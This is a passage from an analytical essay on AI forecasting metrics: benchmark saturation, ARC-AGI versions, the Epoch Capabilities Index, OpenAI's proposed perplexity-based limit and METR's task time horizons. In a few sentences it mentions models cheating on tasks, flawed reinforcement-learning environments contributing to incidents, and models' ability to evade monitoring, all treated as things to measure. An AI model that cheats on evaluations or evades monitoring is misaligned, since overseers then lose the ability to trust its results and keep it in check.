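Benchmark scores usually rise quickly and then flatten as the benchmark saturates. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, where random guessing would get 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but scores rose less than four points over the next two years, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and then 90.2% for GPT-4.1. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have expected rapid gains to continue, while one who saw only the last three scores might have concluded that AI had stalled.

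The ARC-AGI-3 table shows saturation within a single model. With the standard harness, the model's effort levels mostly get distinct scores. With the adapter, they all score between 96.7% and 99.9%, and "high" scores higher than "max". Differences this small do not show which setting is better.

Test makers respond to saturation by releasing harder versions, often under the old name. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol. The next day it released a rebuilt index, version 4.2, with harder tasks and more private test sets. An earlier forecast that some model would reach 70 on "the Intelligence Index" now refers to a different test. OpenAI's launch page likewise labels one of its tests "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)". Astra's 98% on that test may not settle an older FrontierMath forecast, which could have covered a different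 tier or version.

### When replacing a test is fair

François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, and there are now three. The first two use visual puzzles. The third, released in March 2026, requires a player to explore an environment and discover its goal. A sceptic could say that ARC Prize raises the standard whenever machines approach it.

The record of ARC-AGI-2 suggests that a new version of a benchmark does not invalidate results on the old one. ARC Prize had set 85% as the threshold for a grand prize on the test. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, and in December 2026 four teams passed the threshold, with a best score of 91.25%. Faisal reports that the result unlocked the prize and that the four teams shared a further $150,000. A forecast of 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026 was therefore correct, whatever any model scores on ARC-AGI-3.

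Moving the goalposts means applying a new test to an old forecast. A critic would be doing this if they cited low ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2025 as proof that AI could not reason, then dismissed the test once scores were high. A forecasting platform would be doing it if it opened a question about "ARC-AGI" and later decided that the name referred to the newest version.

ARC Prize cautioned that saturation would not prove AGI when it launched ARC-AGI-3, months before Astra's result, so the caution was not an excuse made afterwards. Saturation would not be proof because the test covers a narrow range of situations. Its environments follow fixed rules without chance events, and each has a definite goal, while real life is far more complicated and open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so success in small games is at most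 a necessary condition.

ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that models, even when they solved an environment, would need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported this plainly and called it a milestone, which makes its refusal to declare AGI more credible.

The series is still a poor target for a forecast of AGI. ARC Prize designs each test to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it will keep making new tests as long as its staff can find a gap. If a forecasting question resolved only when they could no longer find one, the resolution date would depend partly on their inventiveness.

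### One scale for many benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks reduces the dependence on any one of them. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare candidates who took different exams. The ECI needs such a method because testers have not run every model on every benchmark, and a simple average would overrate a model that had taken only easy tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks and place models and benchmarks on the same scale.

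The statistical model assigns each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (a) determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

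In a made-up example with a slope of 0.1 and a benchmark of difficulty 150, a model at 169 should score 87% and a model at 174 should score 92%. On a benchmark of difficulty 170, the same models should score about 48% and 60%. The same five-point capability gap produces a much larger difference in scores on the test that neither model has nearly solved.

The equation does not fix the scale's zero or the size of a point. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to set the scale using two reference models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This is why GPT-5 appears in its data as exactly 150 with no margin of error. Epoch AI earlier described frontier progress as about 0.6 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were also about 0.6 units apart.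 On the published scale, a year's progress is well over ten points.

Some findings do not depend on the size of the unit. Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration occurring in April 2024. That ratio would be the same if every point were ten times larger. But it relies on the assumption that a point near the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the top, which the data cannot fully establish.

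Adding data can change old index values, even for models released years ago, because the program estimates all the capabilities together. Suppose two models have nearly equal indices because both scored 98% on every test they took. If they then score 60% and 20% on a harder test, the next calculation must move their indices apart. Only the two reference models are certain to keep their values. A series can also mix values from different calculations. When Epoch AI later extended the series back to March 2022, it used a value for GPT-3.5 from an earlier analysis. A question about the index should specify a dated release, as a question about economic growth would.

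### What a score of 174 means

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. The 20-point gain between the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, took about fourteen months, and the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to the new record took about fifteen.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so ratios of scores have no meaning, and the score does not show that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Nor does the score correspond to any level of human ability. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra may also be less secure than it looks. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 3 Pro's score at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the five-point gap between the two latest records.

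The index has no maximum, but it still needs tests that the best models fail. If a model answered everything correctly, the calculation could show that it was above the hardest benchmark but not how far above. Harness effects also carry over into the index, and the formula magnifies them when benchmark scores are near 100%. In an index that used ARC-AGI-3 alone with a slope of 0.1, the difference between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% would equal 64 points. The real index uses many benchmarks, so one unusual result has much less influence.

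### A limit based on predicting text

Perplexity, a different kind of measure that tracks how well a model predicts text, became politically important in November 2026. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use it to compare their models. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with perplexity as the suggested measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

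Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As the model reads a passage of N tokens, it gives each actual next token a probability p before seeing it. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, here 1.04, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

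OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 of its models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68.

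This measure appeals to forecasters because OpenAI can keep tracking it on the same text long after exam-style benchmarks have saturated. However, the trend has changed abruptly. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the measure fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

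Perplexity is also hard to link to particular abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A forecast of "below 0.70" might therefore be precise and still leave forecasters knowing very little about what it would mean for society.

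Even the precision depends on the measuring conditions. OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own code, which outsiders cannot inspect, and it conceded that the set was small. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, although Don't Worry About the Vase doubted this. Log-perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a model's total log-probability for a passage is −100, its log-perplexity is 1.00 when the tokenizer produces 100 tokens and 0.91 when it produces 110. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the distortion.

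### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve and replied to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

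His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The loss figures below are from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese technology column, and the capability scores are from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
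|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second objection is that companies could easily evade a limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that token a probability of zero. Auditors would catch such an obvious trick. But a company might have honest reasons to adopt a new tokenizer or to train for an objective other than next-token prediction, and then even a competent auditor might struggle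 to tell whether it had cheated.

Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related concern from Anthropic, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

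Pachocki had acknowledged part of this in his post. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties from it: comparing companies, the lack of a link to practical evaluations, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown minimum perplexity. They still favour a limit as part of a larger scheme. They think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set, but Pachocki did not specify who would judge compliance.

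The first objection seems the most serious. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of its size, based on open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A forecaster who used perplexity to measure overall AI progress would miss about half of it.

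Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination covers more of what matters, but each added measure needs its own tests, harnesses and graders.

### The six questions applied to scores and indices

| Question | Single benchmark | Epoch Capabilities Index | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
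| Who publishes the number? | Test makers and AI developers, who may stop once scores flatten. | Epoch AI. Anthropic calculates its own version. | Developers, sometimes on text that outsiders cannot see. |
| Is the unit fixed independently of AI? | No. It is a share of tasks that somebody selected. | No. Two older AI models set the scale. | Partly. Probability has a fixed meaning, but the text and tokenizer affect the result. |
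| Can anyone revise past values? | Yes, through corrected answers, new versions or edited announcements. | Yes. New data can move every model except the two reference points. | Yes, if a developer changes the text or the tokenizer. |
| Is there a ceiling? | Yes, at 100%, or lower if the answer key has errors. | Not in the formula, but the index needs tests that the best models fail. | There is a lowest possible value, which nobody knows. |
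| Can those it measures move it? | Yes. They can train for the test or choose a favourable harness. | Yes, but they have to do well on many tests. | Yes. A limit would give them a reason to make the figure look worse. |
| How closely does it bear on transformation? | Loosely. Most tests are narrow and tidy. | Somewhat more closely, though it measures ability on tests and not use. | Unclear. It misses reinforcement learning, and nobody can say which abilities come with which value. |

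## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Benchmark percentages and index points mean little outside the tests behind them. The nonprofit METR instead measures a model's ability in hours of human work. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Because the length of an hour doesn't change, "a 50% horizon of 40 hours by 2027" seems a safer target than "90% on ARC-AGI-3". But METR has changed the tasks, software and statistics since it introduced the measure in March 2025, which shifted the horizons of models it had already tested.

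### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times people on each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the square root of one times four.

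*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four human attempts. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the time instead.

Each model then tries every task, usually six or eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating.

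The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. METR uses this formula for the probability p that a model completes a task of length t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

A program finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an unknown difficulty. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so twenty variants of one puzzle count for about four and a half tasks (20 ÷ √20).

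The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds of success are (h ÷ t)^β. For a made-up model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, they are simply h ÷ t:

| Length of task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

### Why an 80% horizon is much shorter

The made-up model has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In general, the horizon for any success rate p is

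h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Real slopes can be about that shallow. In March 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

Slopes are shallow because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that sometimes fails on short tasks and sometimes succeeds on very long ones gets a shallow curve, so it reaches 80% success only on tasks much shorter than its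 horizon.

The 80% figure is also less informative than it looks, because METR calculates it from the same two numbers, h and β. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limitations that improving on tasks a model passes only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and the flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks, even if the model did no worse on them. A forecast that the 80% horizon will rise could therefore turn out wrong because a model improved on long tasks.

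METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. For the made-up model it would be 73 seconds. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many very short tasks, and a single faulty one could distort the result.

### What eight hours means

An eight-hour time horizon, as METR measures it, refers to tasks that take people eight hours. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than people do, and a model that ran for eight hours on a simple job would not have shown an eight-hour horizon. METR's figure therefore can't be used to answer the question "Will an AI work on its own for eight hours?"

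METR bases the length of a task on how long it would take a person who is new to the project. Its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an engineer who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check whether they were done successfully. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that the models' scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

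A collection of short tasks doesn't count as one long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. This rule works well for a few hours of debugging, where each fix reveals the next problem, but it becomes harder to apply as projects grow.

### The move to version 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. The new estimates for models it had tested before were quite different:

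| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Suppose a question had asked, "Will METR credit Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of at least five hours?" The answer was no under the first version and yes under the second because the estimate rose by half an hour, although the model had not changed. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes in the first version and from 170 to 729 in the second. Both intervals extend well below and above five hours (300 minutes), so the data never established whether Opus 4.5 met the threshold.

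Changing the software had a smaller effect than changing the tasks, but it could have determined the answer to the same question. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in METR's own software and 270 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 and 164 minutes respectively. METR thinks much of this was random variation between runs, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in METR's software.

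The estimated speed of progress also changed, because older models' estimated horizons fell and newer models' rose. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the 1106 version of GPT-4 in the first version (four doublings) and 59 times in the second (nearly six). METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the rate from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR had no new measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both versions use the old values. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the first version, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

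METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but judged the better suite worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is a sensible choice for a research group, but it amounts to a reinterpretation of any open forecasting question about "METR's time horizon", so the question's rules need to specify which version counts.

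### A mistake in the fitting

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. A penalty on large values of β had made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. According to METR, the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of just over 6% would have put Opus 4.5 back below five hours, so the answer to the invented question could have gone from no to yes and back to no in under three months.

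METR then tested how much other reasonable choices mattered. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured by that March, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes:

- Fitting other plausible curves reduced the horizon by up to about 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.
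- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.
- Allowing for errors in the human times might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to 60%.

In one of these tests, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Without them, the curve fell more steeply among the hard tasks. A developer that made its model more reliable on easy tasks might therefore see its 50% horizon fall.

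METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the estimate depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. The published intervals allow for this and often range from half the estimate to double it.

### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours might well take a person 4 hours or 64.

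METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as already "nearly saturated". Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably on four. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, although no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the crossing point depends largely on the curve's assumed shape.

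On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. It added no later models to the version 1.1 chart. In August METR still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without horizons, and its policy was to publish only estimates it could stand behind.

Limits on measurement can make a forecasting question resolve spuriously. The question "Will METR report a reliable 50% horizon above 24 hours by September 2026?" would have resolved no whatever the models could do, because METR had no means of measuring such a horizon. This limit is harder to notice than a benchmark's ceiling, where scores are near 100%, because a chart without new points can look like a pause in progress.

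### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work.

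Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. "Can finish" doesn't specify a success rate. If a week is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, as with METR's other headline figures, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time might be only a few hours.

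A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is an acceleration relative to some earlier estimates but not others. It is much shorter than the 196 days that METR gave for 2019 onwards and somewhat shorter than the 131 days for 2023 onwards, but longer than the 89 days estimated with version 1.1 for the period since 2024. Newsroom America wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the trend METR announced with it in 2025 was a doubling every seven. A reader who relied on the news story would see a steady trend, while one who went back to the 2025 announcement would think that progress had become twice as fast. Anyone forecasting a doubling time has to state its first and last dates and the version of the suite.

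METR also tried tasks that require judgment and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar". Press accounts of this result differ, since Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar.

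Human raters assigned these scores, which METR could not directly place on its scale of hours. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Forecasters must therefore choose between a curve for checkable tasks, which METR can extend with some effort, and scattered ratings for the work that may matter more.

OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work that its own employees assign to models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), used those figures and comparable ones from Google to argue that the time-horizon chart misleads people about real work. It compared 80% horizons. An extrapolation from METR's chart put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's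 (about 9 minutes).

Much of this very large gap comes from how Naam made the comparison. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours also came from converting capability-index scores into time horizons rather than from a METR measurement, and METR had no dependable readings at that length. Real assignments can also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of them are, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to reach 80% overall. Even so, the remaining gap of more than thirtyfold is strong evidence that a time horizon measured on tidy software tasks does not carry over to ordinary research work, as METR had warned.

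### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall. To estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it, they used item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

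The result was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon across most of that region, a gain of nearly four doublings. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

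The flexible curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did on all twelve measures. It made the largest difference for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of its estimates fell outside METR's published intervals. The flat region matters less for current models, which have horizons of many hours.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially. When they ignored human time and plotted each model's estimated ability on the suite, suitably rescaled, they got almost exactly METR's original chart. METR may therefore have measured general ability on its tasks well, but in units of human time that don't quite fit.

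The main warning is that the roughly straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 40-hour ones, horizons will jump without much change in ability. If some new obstacle appears at that length, horizons will stall while models keep improving on shorter tasks. A forecast of 100 hours depends on how difficulty rises with task length, as well as on progress in AI.

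The unit also works less well outside software. On METR's video-understanding tasks, the time a task took people poorly predicted whether a model would succeed, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. In such fields the formula can still produce a horizon, but it describes very few of the tasks.

### Why a rate can be sturdier than a level

If horizons double every d days, then

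log₂(horizon) = log₂(starting horizon) + days elapsed ÷ d

If METR has overstated the length of every task by the same factor k, every horizon is too high by that factor. This adds log₂ k to every point on the chart, which moves the whole line up. The slope, 1 ÷ d, stays the same, so the doubling time d is still correct.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November 2026 by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for several weaknesses in the times recorded for humans: some tasks had few attempts, some had only estimated times, and METR's averages left out the people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

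Counting failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%, because when half the people who try a task fail, the successful times alone understate its length. METR's own correction for errors in the human times would instead lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so forecasting the level of a horizon partly means predicting which corrections METR will adopt.

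If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, a 2.3-fold error in that length shifts the estimated date of reaching any threshold by about five months (131 × log₂ 2.3 = 157 days). That would hardly matter to a government planning for the 2030s, but it could affect the answer to a forecasting question with a December deadline more than anything the AI companies do.

The protection disappears when the error grows with task length. Suppose the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 256 over 786 days, which is six doublings at 131 days each. If METR had timed the short tasks correctly but recorded the long ones at half their true length, the real increase would be seven doublings, and the doubling time would be 112 days. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short.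 The reanalysis could not test this without further data from METR. The move to version 1.1 had a similar effect, since it lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, and the doubling time changed by a fifth.

Even if the past rate is reliable, a forecast based on it may also be wrong for other reasons. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 results. All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. METR has favoured a constant doubling time because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. Later data can support a constant rate without ruling out a gradual acceleration.

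### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast how long the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. If the horizon kept doubling slightly less than twice a year, as it had since 2019, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have become faster, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

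Cotra revised the forecast after seven weeks. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had already reached a horizon of about 12 hours, and that after ten more months of progress models would probably succeed at more than half of 24-hour tasks. Cotra now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, but added the condition "If we could measure this", because METR's evaluators might struggle to create enough tasks of that length.

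Cotra also doubted whether task length would remain a meaningful concept. A person debugging a failing test for an hour cannot usefully divide the work among ten colleagues, because each step depends on the one before. A program that takes eight hours to write is a little easier to divide. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan and several people working in parallel, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always needs them. So there may be very few month-long tasks that are as hard to divide as the hour of debugging. Most large software projects may be collections of jobs that take a few weeks each.

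If every large project could be split into shorter tasks, a model with a dependable 80-hour horizon could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some copies of the model would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and careful records would replace a shared memory. The horizon would then lose its meaning, since there would be no particular difference between a 200-hour model and a 2,000-hour one. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project need some sense of the whole, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers without it might take two months. But she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

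A colleague at METR proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. Under this rule, the failing test would still take an hour. A project that takes one person a month might take a team a week, if most of it can run in parallel, while a proof that one mathematician must think through for a year would still take close to a year. Team time would probably better reflect how hard a task is to divide. But METR would have to choose the size of the team and how well its members know each other, and it would have to pay whole teams to get real timings. Forecasts in team time could not be compared with forecasts in the current unit, so switching would change what is being forecast, even if the metric kept its name.

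METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, allows a rough check of Cotra's forecasts. If it means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Astra is well above her January median and roughly at the level she gave a 20% chance of passing, but well short of the 100 hours she forecast in March. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months, so if a September model was at 40 hours, the trend would reach 100 in early 2027. However, stronger models have come out since, and the year has a few weeks left.

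A strict judge might still refuse to score the January forecast, because Cotra made it before version 1.1 existed, about a suite that was later expanded, corrected and then replaced. METR does not trust that suite's measurements above 16 hours, so the suite cannot confirm a result of 24 hours. The new suite can, but it uses different tasks, some of them more open-ended. This is a small problem for a personal forecast, because everyone can see that 24 hours was too low. If a bet had depended on whether the result reached 40 hours, both sides would have had a reasonable case. By November, Cotra had turned to how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the subject of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

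### The six questions applied to time horizons

| Question | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the number? | METR, a nonprofit with limited capacity. It skips some models and added none to the version 1.1 chart after May 2026. | METR, though outsiders can recalculate it from the public data. The answer depends on the first and last dates. |
| Is the unit fixed independently of AI? | Mostly. Hours would exist without AI, but METR chooses the tasks and estimates the length of many long ones. | Mostly. It inherits the choice of tasks, but an equal error in every task's length cancels out. |
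| Can anyone revise past values? | Yes. Version 1.1 moved some models by more than half, and the March correction cut recent ones by up to 20%. | Yes. The figure for 2023 onwards went from 165 to 131 days. |
| Is there a ceiling? | Not in the formula. In practice the longest tasks set one, at about 16 hours in version 1.1. | No, but nobody can measure it once the best models pass the longest tasks. |
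| Can those it measures move it? | To some extent. Developers can train for similar software tasks, but most of METR's are private. | Less easily, because it depends on many models from several companies. |
| How closely does it bear on transformation? | Fairly closely for self-contained software work, and much less for work that needs judgment or knowledge of a particular workplace. | It shows how fast that ability is growing, but not what level would transform society. |

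## Share of work automated, revenue and economic growth
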